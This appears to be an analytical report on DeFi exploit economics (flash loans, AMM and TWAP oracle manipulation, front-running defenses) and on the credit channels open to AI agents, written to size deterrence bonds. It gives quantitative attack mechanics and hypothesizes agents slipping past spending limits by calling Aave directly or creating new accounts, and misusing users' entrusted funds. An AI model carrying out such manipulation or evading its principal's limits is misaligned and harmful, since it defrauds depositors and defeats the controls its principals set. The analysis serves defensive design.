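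Such recoveries seem to be rare. According to EconoTimes, the security firm Blockaid looked at 60 major exploits and found none in which a token's issuer had frozen or recovered the money by blacklisting an account. It is therefore safer to base a bond on the full amount an attacker takes than on what would remain if some were recovered.

The dollar value of an attacker's gain also depends on the valuation date. The first bZx attacker's 1,193 ETH was worth about $316,000 at the price on the day of the attack, but The Daily Hodl (2020) valued it at $275,344 less than two weeks later.

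A loss is usually larger than the attacker's gain, so a bond based on losses will normally be too large rather than too small. But the gain could exceed the recorded loss if the attacker also bet on a fall in the protocol's token and profited from traders whose losses do not appear in the record. Zhou and colleagues measured these price falls separately and did not add them to the $3.24 billion.

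### Attackers' hidden wealth

On a public blockchain, researchers can see how much money an attacker used, but not how much they had. Zhou and colleagues tried to trace where 261 attackers' accounts first got their funds. For 49% of the attackers, they traced the funds to a centralized exchange, often through several other accounts. For another 36%, they could trace the funds only as far as Tornado Cash, which hides where money came from.

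About 15% of the attackers had withdrawn money directly from an exchange, which might be able to identify them. The transfer shows only how much the attacker chose to move. Someone who sends $500 to a new account to pay for gas could have $500 or $50 million elsewhere. In 13 incidents, the researchers linked the attacker's account to one from another attack, so some attackers may already have been rich from earlier thefts.

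Low outlays therefore do not show that the attackers were poor. The outlay is still the more relevant figure for a bond, because the designer, like the researchers, cannot see what an account's owner has elsewhere. An agent's account may hold $1,000 while its principal has far more or nothing else. If someone can take millions through an account that never held more than a few hundred dollars of its own money, the balance does not limit the gain, whoever owns the account.

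### Eight attacks compared

The table gives values at prices on or near the day of each attack. Borrowed capital excludes money lent by the victim.

| Attack | Own capital | Borrowed capital | Gain | Victims' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bZx, February 15, 2020 | $132 in fees | $2.6 million | $316,000 | $617,000 |
| bZx, February 18, 2020 | $119 in fees | $2.0 million | $635,000 | $720,000 |
| Cream, October 2021 | Little beyond fees | $2.5 billion | Up to $130 million | $130 million |
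| Beanstalk, April 2022 | $212,000 | Just over $1 billion | $76 million | $182 million |
| Mango, October 2022 | $10–14 million | No outside loan known; leveraged futures | About $100 million | $110–116 million |
| JELLY on Hyperliquid, March 2025 | $7.2 million | No outside loan known; leveraged futures | Between −$0.9 million and zero | None for the vault, which gained $0.7 million |
| Cetus, May 2025 | Unknown | Flash loan of unknown size | Unknown | $223 million |
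| Bunni, 2025 | Unknown | $3 million (one weak source) | Unknown | $8.4 million |

The bZx and Cream attackers all put in little more than fees, but the Cream attacker took about 400 times as much as the first bZx attacker, so their own capital cannot explain the difference. Eisenberg, who attacked Mango, put in about 50 to 65 times as much as the Beanstalk attacker but gained only about a third more.

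The size of the loan is not a good guide to the value extracted either. The second bZx attacker gained 32 cents for each dollar borrowed, while the Cream attacker gained about 5 cents. In the Bunni attack, the victims lost more than the attacker borrowed.

These eight attacks are not a random sample, so a correlation calculated from them would mean little. But one exception is enough to disprove a limit on gains, and the Beanstalk and Cream attackers gained more than any modest multiple of their own capital. A designer should therefore not rely on an agent's limited capital to keep its gain small when an attack fits into one transaction.

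The table does not show that this is true of every attack. Eisenberg and the JELLY attackers each needed millions of dollars as margin. The JELLY attackers put in more than 30 times as much as the Beanstalk attacker but gained nothing, because Hyperliquid's validators intervened.

Failed attempts like theirs are mostly missing from the datasets. Hall and Stieger counted successful attacks, and a failed flash loan transaction usually attracts no attention because it takes nobody's money. Including failures would lower the average gain but not change the largest gain, which is what a bond has to cover.

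A bigger gap is attacks that were never tried because the person who found the weakness lacked the money. Someone with $1,000 who discovered Mango's weakness before Eisenberg did could not have emptied its lending pool, and no dataset would include them. Every successful attacker had or borrowed enough money, so looking only at successes makes capital seem less of an obstacle than it is. This matters little when a flash loan can fund the whole attack, but for attacks that last minutes or days, we cannot tell from the data how many people lacked the money to exploit a weakness they had found.

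## What limits the gain when capital does not

Unlike the data on past attacks, a simple model can show how much the same attacker would gain with more or less money.

### The general formula

Suppose an attacker has own capital W and can borrow up to D, at a cost of r for each unit borrowed. Using an amount A brings a profit of Π(A) before borrowing costs. The attacker borrows only what they lack, so their largest possible gain is

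G = max [Π(A) − r × max(A − W, 0)], for A between 0 and W + D.

In a typical attack, profit rises with A only up to some amount A*. Beyond that, there is nothing left to take from the victim, or the attacker's own trades become too expensive. If an attacker's own and borrowed money total less than A*, more capital would increase the gain. Once the total reaches A*, another dollar of the attacker's own money saves only the cost of borrowing that dollar. If borrowing is free, every attacker who can reach A* gains Π(A*), even one who starts with nothing.

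The bZx attacks were in this second range, since the best versions that Qin and colleagues found did not need the whole flash loan.

### A lender that trusts one pool

In a simple example, a lender holds L ETH and accepts a token as collateral. It reads the token's price from a constant-product pool with x ETH on one side. An attacker takes a flash loan, spends F ETH on the token in that pool, pledges every token to the lender, borrows as much ETH as allowed, repays the flash loan and abandons the tokens.

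The purchase multiplies the pool's price by (1 + F/x)², but the attacker pays on average only 1 + F/x times the opening price. The lender therefore values the tokens at F × (1 + F/x), which is more than they cost. With a loan-to-value ratio of c, and ignoring fees, the gain is

min(L, c × F × (1 + F/x)) − F.

The table uses c = 2/3, x = 1,000 and L = 5,000.

| ETH spent on tokens | Stated value of tokens | Loan | Gain |
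|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 313 | 208 | −42 |
| 500 | 750 | 500 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,333 | 333 |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 2,284 | 7,500 | 5,000 | 2,716 |
| 3,000 | 12,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| 5,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

Spending less than 500 ETH is not profitable. Above that, the gain rises quickly until the attacker has spent about 2,284 ETH and the lender has nothing left to lend. Any further spending only raises the price the attacker pays for the tokens.

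Without credit, the gain would depend heavily on a person's wealth. Someone with 500 ETH would gain nothing, someone with 1,000 would gain 333, and someone with 2,000 would gain six times that. With a flash loan, someone with no ETH gains the same 2,716 ETH as someone who already has 100,000, minus a loan fee of 0.05%, or about 1 ETH.

If the pool held 10,000 ETH instead of 1,000, the attacker would have to spend 5,000 ETH just to break even. That is everything the lender has, so the best possible gain is zero. In general, the attacker breaks even when c × (1 + F/x) = 1, or F = x × (1/c − 1). They profit only by spending more than this and receiving a larger loan than they spent. The lender is therefore safe from this attack if

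L ≤ x × (1/c − 1).

At a loan-to-value ratio of two-thirds, the lender can lend up to half as much ETH as the pool holds. The limit falls to a quarter of the pool's ETH at a ratio of 80%.

### When the attacker can sell the tokens back

The safety rule assumes that the attacker pledges every token they buy, as the second bZx attacker did. It fails if they buy far more than they need, pledge a few and sell the rest back to the pool before the transaction ends.

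An attacker can gain about 4,460 ETH using the pool with 10,000 ETH, where the rule puts the gain at zero, even if the pool charges a 0.3% fee. Spending a flash loan of 30,000 ETH on the token raises its price about sixteenfold. At that price, about 6% of the purchased tokens are enough collateral to borrow the lender's 5,000 ETH. Selling the rest back recovers roughly 29,460 ETH, so the attacker spends about 540 ETH to obtain 5,000. The deeper pool requires a larger flash loan, but the loan costs almost nothing.

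The model overstates the lender's safety in two other ways. An attacker may be able to buy collateral elsewhere at the normal price, as the second bZx attacker did at Synthetix. x can also shrink, because the people who supplied the pool's reserves can withdraw them. *Oracle Manipulation 101* (2024), a post by the developer group Wonderland, points out that a lender cannot know whether those reserves will stay.

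Market depth becomes a real cost only when the attacker cannot sell back at the distorted price. Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, calculate that cost. To multiply the pool's price by r, an attacker has to pay in x × (√r − 1) ETH. Valued at the true price, the tokens they receive are worth less than this by

x × (√r + 1/√r − 2).

Raising the price fourfold therefore takes as much ETH as the pool already holds, and the attacker loses half of it. Both amounts are proportional to the pool's depth. Müller and colleagues consider an oracle safe if this loss is much greater than anything an attacker could gain from the false price.

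A lender can also combine prices from several pools, and whether the average or the median protects better depends on how far the attacker needs to move the price. Suppose eleven pools hold 1,000 ETH each and nobody trades between them. An attacker can raise the average price elevenfold by multiplying one pool's price by 111, at a loss of about 8,600 ETH. Raising the median elevenfold requires moving six pools, at a loss of about 9,700 ETH. For small distortions, the average costs more to move. If arbitrageurs keep the pools in line with each other, the choice makes no difference, because the attacker has to move all eleven, at a loss of about 17,800 ETH.

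### Limits that more credit does not raise

An attacker who can sell tokens back still cannot borrow more than the lender has. *Oracle Manipulation 101* gives the amount taken as the smaller of the permitted loan and the lender's reserves. It explains that the reserves so often set the limit because a borrower who defaults has in effect sold the collateral to the lender, and the lender, unlike an exchange pool, pays the same price for every token until its money runs out. Eisenberg stopped at $114 million because Mango had nothing more to lend.

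The same reasoning applies to an attack on several contracts at once. Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the most that someone can gain from a given blockchain state by choosing which transactions to run and in what order. *A theoretical basis for MEV* (2023) defines a "universal" version, which is what anyone could extract, regardless of identity, if they have or can buy the tokens they need. *A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions* (2026) develops this for "wealthy adversaries", who always have enough tokens to inflict the greatest possible loss on the contracts they attack. It shows that extractable value stops rising once the attacker's wallet is large enough, and gives flash loans as a case where the wealthy-adversary version applies.

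This is the reachable value in formal terms. The definition already assumes unlimited tokens, so a new flash lender does not raise this value and only increases the number of people who could take the full amount. Calculating it is difficult because it requires finding the best attack, which may depend on an undiscovered flaw. The total held by the contracts is an upper limit that is easy to look up, but it may be far above what any attack could take, and it leaves out profits from side bets elsewhere.

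Attackers also have to sell what they take, unless they take something sound. If they sell tokens with a market value of S into a pool with x ETH, they receive

x × S / (x + S),

which is always less than x. Tokens nominally worth 10,000 ETH would bring only 909 ETH from a pool that holds 1,000. A flash loan doesn't help, because it adds no buyers. This is why Beanstalk's attacker could not profit from 36 million Beans, and why attackers prefer to borrow ETH or dollar-linked tokens against a doubtful asset. They can sell those slowly, with little effect on the price.

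### Prices averaged over time

A protocol can prevent the cheap reversal by reading an average of past prices instead of the current one. The usual average is the time-weighted average price (TWAP). Ethereum adds transactions in blocks, one every 12 seconds. ChainSecurity's *Why is Oracle Manipulation after the Merge so cheap?* (2022) explains that the oracle uses the price at the end of each block, and the protocol averages these prices over a fixed period.

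An attacker who raises a price and lowers it again within one transaction does not change the time-averaged price. To change it, they have to leave the price distorted when the block ends, but a flash loan must be repaid before then. The money tied up in the distorted pool must therefore be their own or come from a longer loan. Like a vote snapshot, time-averaging makes capital a limit again only for attackers who cannot get such a loan.

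Manipulating a price over several blocks also exposes the attacker to arbitrageurs, who sell into the pool at the start of the next block and bring the price back down. Suppose an attacker wants a 100-block average to show twice the true price, using a pool with 10,000 ETH. Doubling the price again in every block would cost about 1,200 ETH each time and 121,000 ETH in total, by Müller and colleagues' formula. ChainSecurity describes a cheaper method: raise the price to 101 times its true level in a single block and leave it alone for the other 99. That would cost about 81,500 ETH, but the attacker would need 90,500 ETH at once.

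*TWAP Oracle Attacks* (Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer, 2022) introduced this single-block attack to challenge the belief that the cost rises in proportion to the averaging period. In the example, doubling that period to 200 blocks would raise the cost by only about half.

### Validators with consecutive blocks

Nearly all of that cost is the loss to arbitrageurs, which some validators can avoid. Since 2022, Ethereum has chosen the validator for each block several minutes in advance. A validator due to produce two blocks in a row can distort the price at the end of the first and reverse the trade at the start of the second. Nobody else can trade in between, so the attacker pays little more than the pool's fees. Mackinga and colleagues found that this makes manipulation orders of magnitude cheaper.

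Chances to produce two blocks in a row are fairly common. ChainSecurity calculated that someone with 0.15% of all staked ETH, worth about $35 million in August 2022, would get one every 62 days on average. An attacker who can privately send a transaction to the first block's producer only needs to control the second block.

But the attacker still needs capital, and how much depends heavily on the type of average. Uniswap's third version uses a geometric mean, which reduces the effect of extreme values. To multiply an N-block average by g while distorting only k blocks, an attacker must multiply the price in those blocks by g^(N/k). *Uniswap v3 TWAP Oracles in Proof of Stake* (Adams, Wan and Zinsmeister, 2022) applies this to raising a 30-minute average, or 150 blocks, by 20%. With one distorted block, the price would have to rise by a factor of more than 700 billion. With two, the factor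 is about 870,000, with ten about 15, and with thirty only 2.5.

For a large pool of USDC and ETH, the one-block version would have required about $710 billion, more USDC than exists. The two-block version required $978 million. To reverse it safely, the attacker would have to control three blocks in a row. That happens about once in five months for a validator with 1% of the stake and 181 times a month for one with 10%.

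Adams and colleagues, who worked at Uniswap, thought that validators of that size would not risk their reputation. This seems reasonable for a large staking company, but the capital requirement is the stronger protection because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A flash loan can't supply $978 million for two blocks, so an attacker would have to own the money or borrow it another way.

They also considered adding about $1.2 million of reserves spread over a very wide price range, which would have raised the capital needed for the one-block version by some $360 billion. This would do little against attacks over longer runs of blocks, because those involve less extreme prices. Another option is to limit how far the recorded price can move in one update. With a limit of 2.5-fold, an attacker would have to distort 30 of the 150 blocks, and a validator with 30% of the stake would have about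 one chance in 2,000 of managing this in a given half-hour. The limit would also make the average slower to catch up after a genuine crash or surge.

Some protocols stopped using these averages. *TWAP oracle extension to mitigate the risk of oracle manipulation under PoS*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives the example of Euler, which moved several markets to Chainlink.

### Where averages fail

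An average price protects a lender only if it covers a long enough period. *ACon²* (2022) names too short a period as the main cause of an attack on the lending protocol Inverse Finance. But an average over a long period lags behind the market. If a token collapses, the average stays close to the old price, and anyone can pledge the token as collateral for more than it is worth without manipulating anything. *Ormer* (2024) makes both criticisms and proposes a different way to filter out extreme prices.

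Prediction markets face a similar choice. Polymarket runs short contracts on whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise or fall. Until August 2026, it settled them on single prices at the opening and the close. It now uses the average price over the 60 seconds before each. According to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), pushing the price in the last ten seconds moves the settlement price only a sixth as much as before. A manipulator can make up for this by pushing for the whole minute, which is still short, though doing so takes more money or more time.

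Averages also rely on arbitrageurs to correct manipulated prices, but arbitrageurs may have nowhere to trade. *Oracle Manipulation 101* describes an attack on a Rari lending pool that accepted FLOAT, a thinly traded token. FLOAT's reserves on Uniswap covered only prices between $1.16 and $1.74, so pushing the price beyond that range cost nothing. Arbitrageurs could not bring the price back down because no other market had enough FLOAT for them to buy and resell. The attacker waited a few blocks for the average to rise, then borrowed more than $1 million against 10,000 FLOAT. An attacker in such a market has to wait but needs hardly any capital, so averaging does not restore the capital limit there. The most exposed tokens are small ones that people with little money could manipulate anyway.

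Price averages also do nothing about flaws in a protocol's logic, like those at Hedgey and Euler.

### Rivals who copy the attack

Other people can also reduce an attacker's gain by copying the attack and running the copy first. Many transactions wait in a public queue, called the mempool, before a block includes them. Anyone watching the queue can test a pending transaction, see that it would make money, and submit a copy that sends the profit to themselves. They can get the copy processed first by offering a higher fee, which is known as front-running. *The Blockchain Imitation Game* (2023) presents a tool that builds such copies automatically in about 0.07 seconds. The paper suggests that the operators who assemble blocks could use the same method to intercept attacks and refund the victims.

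Deng, Zhao and colleagues describe a defense of this kind, FrontDef, in *A Robust Front-Running Methodology for Malicious Flash-Loan DeFi Attacks*. It runs each pending transaction on a private copy of the blockchain and flags any that uses a flash loan and makes an unusually large profit. It then copies the attacker's contract, removes any code that stops others from using it, and sends the copy with a higher fee. FrontDef produced working copies in all 24 test cases, 21 of which were real attacks.

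Alhaidari and colleagues tried to make the attack fail instead of copying it. When their tool, FlashGuard, detects a suspicious flash loan, it sends a tiny payment involving the victim's contract to change the contract's state from what the attacker expected. It detected all 20 past attacks in their test, in 0.15 seconds on average, and they estimate that it could have saved $405.7 million. The Cream and Euler attacks account for about 80% of that figure. It is doubtful that FlashGuard would have stopped these attacks, because the payment, as they describe it, ends by reverting, and a reverted transaction has no effect on the contract's state.

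All these tools must detect the attack before it happens. *BACKRUNNER* (Shou, Ke and colleagues, 2024) examined 158 transactions from 54 attacks between January 2023 and May 2024 and found that only 17 had been publicly visible in advance. Most of the other attackers avoided the public queue, for example by sending their transactions privately to block builders, the firms that assemble most blocks. Front-running bots intercepted 18 of the 158 transactions and rescued less than $31.5 million, or 8.7% of the losses.

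Even a successful interception may save little, because the bots bid against each other. Shou and colleagues set up a contract with $3,000 in it and attacked it themselves through the public queue. At least six bots tried to take the money first, making 189 bids in under 600 milliseconds and raising the fee rate from 10 to 60,000 units. After fees, less than $500 was left.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in November 2026, when attackers took $3.42 million from K3 Capital's sBOLD vault in eight minutes. Radar Digital's *Ethereum* reports that a bot copied the exploit and withdrew $1.91 million of that, so the original attacker got at most about $1.5 million. Block builders received $1.78 million, largely from bidding for priority. This competition, which did not depend on how much capital the attacker had, roughly halved the attacker's gain but did not save the depositors' money.

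### Acting before or after the attack

Shou and colleagues' tool, BACKRUNNER, doesn't rely on detecting the attack in the queue. In 50 of the 54 cases, the attacker put a contract on the blockchain at least one second before using it. BACKRUNNER analyzes such new contracts, works out missing details such as the size of the flash loan, and carries out the attack first to move the money to safety. An attacker can avoid this by creating and using the contract in the same transaction.

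The tool also adapts known attacks to similar contracts that are still at risk. This can matter more than stopping the first theft. At Curve, attackers took $11 million in the first attack and more than $60 million in later attacks on similar contracts. At a smaller project, INS20, the first attacker took $2,000 and later ones took more than $692,000.

In tests on attacks from 2023, BACKRUNNER could have rescued more than $410 million. During two months of real use, it rescued $11.2 million in 28 incidents. These results suggest that defenders can limit the damage when an attacker returns for more or the same flaw exists elsewhere. Defenders can do much less when a single private transaction creates the contract, takes the flash loan and empties the only target.

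## Which credit an AI agent can use

An attack that fits into one transaction needs only a flash loan. Other attacks need money for several blocks, overnight or for a month, so an AI agent can carry them out only if someone lends it the money for that long.

A lender can protect itself by holding security it can keep without anyone's cooperation, or by lending to someone it can sue. An AI agent can pledge tokens as easily as a person can, but nobody can sue it. Digital Bytes' *AI agents now have on-chain credit*, a newsletter article, points out that AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who assign responsibility to the people or companies behind an agent because the agent has no intentions. A lender without security therefore has to identify those people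 or companies, usually with the same checks banks make on new customers.

An agent that holds its own private key can borrow without asking anyone. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, argues that a wallet only lets an agent trade and pay without a person approving each step, and does not make it autonomous, as is commonly claimed. Administrators can still shut down the server on which the agent runs, but that does not undo a completed transaction.

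A principal can instead give the agent an account whose contract enforces rules, such as a daily limit or a list of permitted recipients. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists such policies among the useful things blockchains can provide for agents, but warns that "Blockchain does not make agents trustworthy".

### Flash loans and the weakness of a budget

Any blockchain account can take a flash loan, whether a person or an AI agent controls it. The agent needs only enough money to pay gas fees and the ability to deploy a contract.

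Floe Labs, a company that sells credit and payment services to developers of AI agents, publishes a software kit with 45 actions that an agent can call, including flash loans. The kit's existence does not show that agents use flash loans. Blockchain records cannot show this either, because they record what an account did but not who or what decided to do it.

A spending limit gives little protection against flash loans. Suppose a principal lets an agent spend $100 a day. If the agent takes a flash loan of $100 million, the money passes through its contract and returns to the lender. The agent's account pays only the gas, so the agent stays within its budget. A rule limiting which contracts the account may call would work better, since it could block both calls to the lender and the creation of new contracts.

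Wallet software does not always impose such a rule. MetaMask, a widely used wallet, has a version for AI agents. According to MetaMask's *Lend and borrow with Aave V3*, this version has a command for depositing money with Aave but none for borrowing, so an agent borrows through a general command for sending transactions. Without further restrictions, an agent could use a command like that to reach a flash lender too.

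Even a strict rule covers only one account. Creating another is free, so an agent that can generate a key and get someone to send it a few dollars has an unrestricted account.

### Loans against collateral

Aave and similar protocols also lend to any account, but the agent's assets limit how much it can borrow. An agent with $1,000 can typically borrow no more than about $800, and it can keep the loan for as long as the collateral holds its value.

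Floe Labs offers secured loans to AI agents. According to the company's *Agent Operators*, an agent can deposit USDC and borrow up to 95% of the deposit, also in USDC, for between one day and a year. An agent that deposits $10,000 can therefore spend at most $9,500, which is less than it could have spent without the loan. The company also accepts ether and bitcoin tokens as collateral, which an agent might want to keep while it spends dollars.

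Floe Labs reports over 3,000 secured credit lines and no defaults. Even if accurate, this is weak evidence that agents repay their debts, because an agent that kept a $9,500 loan would lose its $10,000 deposit. The company plans to lend qualified agents up to 150% of their deposits, relying on money the agents' customers owe them. An agent could then deposit $10,000, borrow $15,000 and gain $5,000 by disappearing, unless the lender collected from those customers.

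An agent without assets can borrow against its principal's assets. Aave calls this credit delegation, where one account supplies the collateral and lets another borrow against it. Aave's *Credit Delegation*, documentation for an early version, describes a contract that enforces a limit for each borrower.

*Agent Credit*, by the developer aaronjmars, is an add-on that gives AI agents access to this feature. In its example, the principal deposits assets worth $10,000, which support loans of $8,000, and lets the agent borrow up to 500 USDC and 0.1 ETH. The borrowed tokens go to the agent's wallet, but the principal owes the debt.

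The add-on also blocks loans above a set size and loans that would bring the principal's position too close to liquidation. These checks run in the agent's own software, so an agent that holds its own key could bypass them by calling Aave directly. Only the permission recorded on the blockchain is a firm limit. The add-on's page includes an automated security scan, with a warning that malicious instructions could make an agent borrow the full amount and a recommendation that users start with $50 to $100.

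With delegation, the agent's own balance no longer limits what it can take. An agent with nothing in its wallet could take everything its principal had permitted it to borrow, or the full $8,000 if the principal had set no limit.

### Margin and perpetual futures

Some blockchain exchanges, including Hyperliquid, let people trade perpetual futures without identifying themselves. An agent needs only an account and some margin to trade there. Its margin, the permitted leverage and any cap on positions limit the size of the trade, and the agent can hold the position until the margin runs out.

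With $1,000 and tenfold leverage, an agent can hold a $10,000 position, which is far too small to repeat the attack on Mango. Eisenberg needed two accounts to trade with himself, and here an agent has one practical advantage, because software can open and run many accounts at almost no cost.

Centralized exchanges and brokers usually identify their customers, so an agent trades there through its principal's account, and the principal is responsible for the losses. Customers can evade the identity check, as Eisenberg did when he opened one of his accounts with false identification.

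### Unsecured loans and reputation

An agent that could borrow millions without collateral and keep the money overnight could attack protocols that are safe from flash loans. In 2026, several companies offered agents unsecured credit or announced that they would, but there is little evidence of lending on that scale.

Blockchain lenders rarely make unsecured loans to anyone. DefiLlama's *The Return of Uncollateralised Lending in Crypto* compares the three largest unsecured lending protocols with collateralized platforms such as Aave, which had $19.8 billion of active loans. In traditional finance, about 72% of consumer and business credit other than mortgages is unsecured. Banks can lend this way because they know who their borrowers are and can sue them.

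In April 2026, Bank of Bots announced what it described as the first loan to an AI agent. According to FF News' *Bank of Bots Emerges from Stealth to Launch the First Financial Infrastructure* (2026), the agent applied for the loan, signed the agreement with its own key and received USDC in a wallet it controlled. The lender based its decision partly on the agent's past transactions, but the agent's human operator also had to pass an identity check. The announcement did not include the size of the loan.

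Other products are at an early stage:

- Floe Labs lists unsecured credit as a preview, while its secured loans are generally available.
- t54's *Claw Credit* is open by invitation. An agent has to submit its core code and records of its reasoning, and fuller records bring a higher limit.
- Circle, which issues USDC, lists a company called Bond in its partner directory. Bond describes credit lines for agents with good trust scores, but the listing is an advertisement and gives no evidence of loans.
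- Clawloan, another lender for agents, held $71 and had made no loans in February 2026, according to *Why Agents Shouldn't Borrow Money* (George, 2026), a blog post published under an AI agent's name.

Claw Credit might also leave an agent's user with the debt. A security scan by ClawHub, the directory that distributes it, found no visible spending limits or requirement for the user's approval, so an agent could run up debts on the user's credit line.

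*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents without assets stake their reputation in place of collateral, so that a default damages their ability to do business. But the proposal also lets each agent issue its own identity as soon as it starts running, so an agent that defaults could return under a new one.

ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum, gives each agent a unique token as an identifier and lets clients attach public feedback to it. According to Digital Bytes, it was deployed on January 29, 2026. Gatta and colleagues distinguish this "protocol identity" from an economic identity, meaning a lasting connection to the person or firm that profits. A lender can look up a registered agent's history but cannot tell from the registry whether a new agent belongs to someone who defaulted last week.

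A bad borrower can also build a good record before defaulting. Suppose an agent spends $200 on interest and fees for small loans that it repays, and its record then qualifies it for a $5,000 credit line. If it keeps the $5,000 and starts again under another name, it has to spend another $200 to rebuild its record. It also loses any honest business the old name would have brought, which may be worth a lot to an established agent but very little to one created to default.

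George's post suggests giving agents a specific service on credit instead of lending them money. A lender would pay for the computing or data an agent needs to complete a job, then collect its share when the customer pays. The agent could still fail to repay, but it could not use the loan to buy tokens or votes.

### Cards and payment mandates

A principal can let an agent use their credit card. The card's limit and the principal's instructions cap how much the agent can borrow, and payment is due when the bill arrives. The principal owes the debt, and the card issuer loses money if the principal cannot pay.

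Some providers now issue cards for agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) reported in August that the financial technology company Mercury had launched cards that let an agent pay without using a human's card. This makes it easier to tell the agent's payments from an employee's, but the company using the agent is still responsible for them.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard originally from Google, records what the user has permitted. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a purchase without the user present works as follows:

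1. The user signs an "open" mandate that sets conditions, such as a budget and the cards the agent may use.
2. The agent finds something to buy and signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase.
3. The provider of the card details checks that the purchase meets the user's conditions before it releases them.
4. The merchant checks its own mandate and takes the payment.

For example, a user could ask for two concert tickets and let the agent spend up to $1,000. The agent can then use up to $1,000 of the user's credit, no matter how little money it has. AP2 requires ordinary, predictable code to do the checks and treats the agent as a potential attacker.

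The rule that an agent may not use an open mandate for another purchase unless the merchant or card provider rejected the earlier one is weaker, because it is addressed to the agent. A provider that wants to guarantee the $1,000 limit should therefore keep its own record of what the agent has spent. AP2 also leaves others to resolve disputes. The signed mandates can prove what the user authorized, but they do not determine who pays for a mistake.

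On July 28, Lumar (2026) listed AP2 as in early pilots, with no verified production use by outside companies. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced the protocol's transfer to an industry body that develops authentication standards. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reported in April that the alliance was setting up two groups on agents' identity and payments.

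Card credit is hard to use in a DeFi attack if the agent can pay only ordinary merchants. But Floe Labs lets customers buy USDC with a credit card. If a principal's instructions allow such a purchase, the agent can turn card credit into tokens and use them anywhere on the blockchain, so limits on what an agent may buy matter as well as limits on how much it spends.

### Paying for computing afterward

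Cloud computing companies commonly bill business customers after use. An agent with access to such an account can use computing power on credit, up to the provider's usage limits. The principal owes the bill, and the provider bears the loss if nobody pays.

Computing is not money, so an agent cannot use it directly to move a price, but it can use it to look for flaws in contracts. Finding the flaw was probably the largest investment in the bZx attacks. An agent that does not intend to pay for computing could also profit by turning it into money inefficiently. For example, it could run up a $1,000 bill to mine $100 of cryptocurrency and disappear with the $100, whereas a customer who paid the bill would lose $900.

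Many new payment systems for agents avoid this risk by taking payment immediately. x402 is a standard that lets an online service charge a program for each request. The server replies to a request with a price, the program sends the request again with a signed payment, and the server provides the service once the payment goes through. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in July that the foundation in charge of x402 was operating with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Amazon Web Services.

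x402 has broad support but not yet steady use. HODL FM's *Big Tech Backs x402 Open Payment Protocol* (2026), citing Dune Analytics data, reports 13.7 million x402 transactions in one week of November 2025. In early 2026, weekly totals ranged from about 29,000 to 1.1 million.

x402 could have included credit. In *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*, Allen, Whiteside and colleagues at the internet company Cloudflare proposed a "deferred" option, under which a program would sign a promise and pay later. Cloudflare was already testing something similar in a private trial, in which programs that collect web pages paid one combined bill at the end of each day. The most a site could lose to a defaulter was therefore about a day's charges.

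x402's *Payment Schemes* does not include the deferred option among the three it describes. Two of these charge for a single request, either at a fixed price or according to use. The third combines many small payments and settles them later, which looks like credit, but x402 requires the buyer to put money into a payment channel beforehand. An agent using any of them needs to have the money already or borrow it elsewhere. Floe Labs' *x402 Credit Facilitator* offers such a loan, secured by collateral that the principal provides.

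### Money that users entrust to an agent

An agent can control far more money than it owns without borrowing anything. Suppose an agent has $1,000 of its own and invests $2,000 for each of 500 users. It controls $1 million of their money, a thousand times its own capital, and pays no interest. The agent can use each user's money until that user withdraws it or the agent's permission to use it ends.

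An agent entrusted with users' money can use it for several attacks that a flash loan cannot fund. In the earlier overnight vote example, the attacker needed $900,000 of collateral. This agent could pledge its users' money before midnight, borrow the governance tokens, then return the tokens and recover the collateral in the morning. Users who checked only their balances would see almost no change, while the DAO could lose its treasury. If the plan failed and the collateral was lost, the users would bear the loss.

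A dishonest agent could also take the users' money, up to $1 million in this example. Letting the agent trade but not withdraw money would prevent simple theft, but the agent could still buy a thinly traded token with the users' money and sell its own holdings of that token at the inflated price. The first bZx attacker did much the same with bZx lenders' money.

Financial companies are beginning to give agents this kind of access. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reported in September that Ant International had introduced a business account from which AI agents can move money under set permissions. Bond's listing also describes vaults in which investors would supply money to successful trading agents, but these too have only been announced.

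The amount to look up is the total that an agent's permissions let it move across all its users. A count of loans would not include this money, because the users have not lent anything, and the agent's own balance does not include it either.

### The channels compared

| Channel | Who can use it | What limits the size | How long it lasts | Who bears a default | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
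| Flash loan | Any blockchain account | The lender's pools | One transaction | Nobody | Available; included in one software kit for agents |
| Loan against own collateral | Any blockchain account | The collateral's value | Until repayment or liquidation | Depositors, if the collateral falls short | Available |
| Delegated credit | Accounts the principal approves | The approved amount | Until repayment or liquidation | The principal | Available |
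| Perpetual futures | Any account on some exchanges; identified customers on others | Margin, leverage and position caps | While the margin lasts | Other traders or the exchange's fund | Available without a special product |
| Unsecured credit | Agents the lender accepts, sometimes with an identified operator | The lender's assessment | The agreed term | The lender, unless the principal is liable | Previews, invitations and one announced loan |
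| Card or payment mandate | Agents of a cardholder | Card limit and mandate | Until the bill is due | The principal, then the issuer | Agent cards launched; AP2 in early pilots |
| Postpaid computing and services | Agents of an account holder | The provider's usage limits | Until the bill is due | The principal, then the provider | Ordinary cloud billing available; x402 requires funds upfront |
| Entrusted funds | Agents that users choose | Deposits and permissions | Until users withdraw | The users | Agent bank account launched; agent vaults announced |

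## How to size a bond for an agent that can borrow

A designer who wants to deter an agent with a bond has to consider all the money the agent can use, including loans and users' deposits. The argument has three steps:

1. If an agent that cheats forfeits a bond B with probability p, the bond deters a profit-seeking agent only if p × B exceeds the gain G.
2. With ample credit, G depends on the reachable value, whatever the agent owns.
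3. A bond scaled to the agent's wealth, or to its usual transactions, can therefore be far too small.

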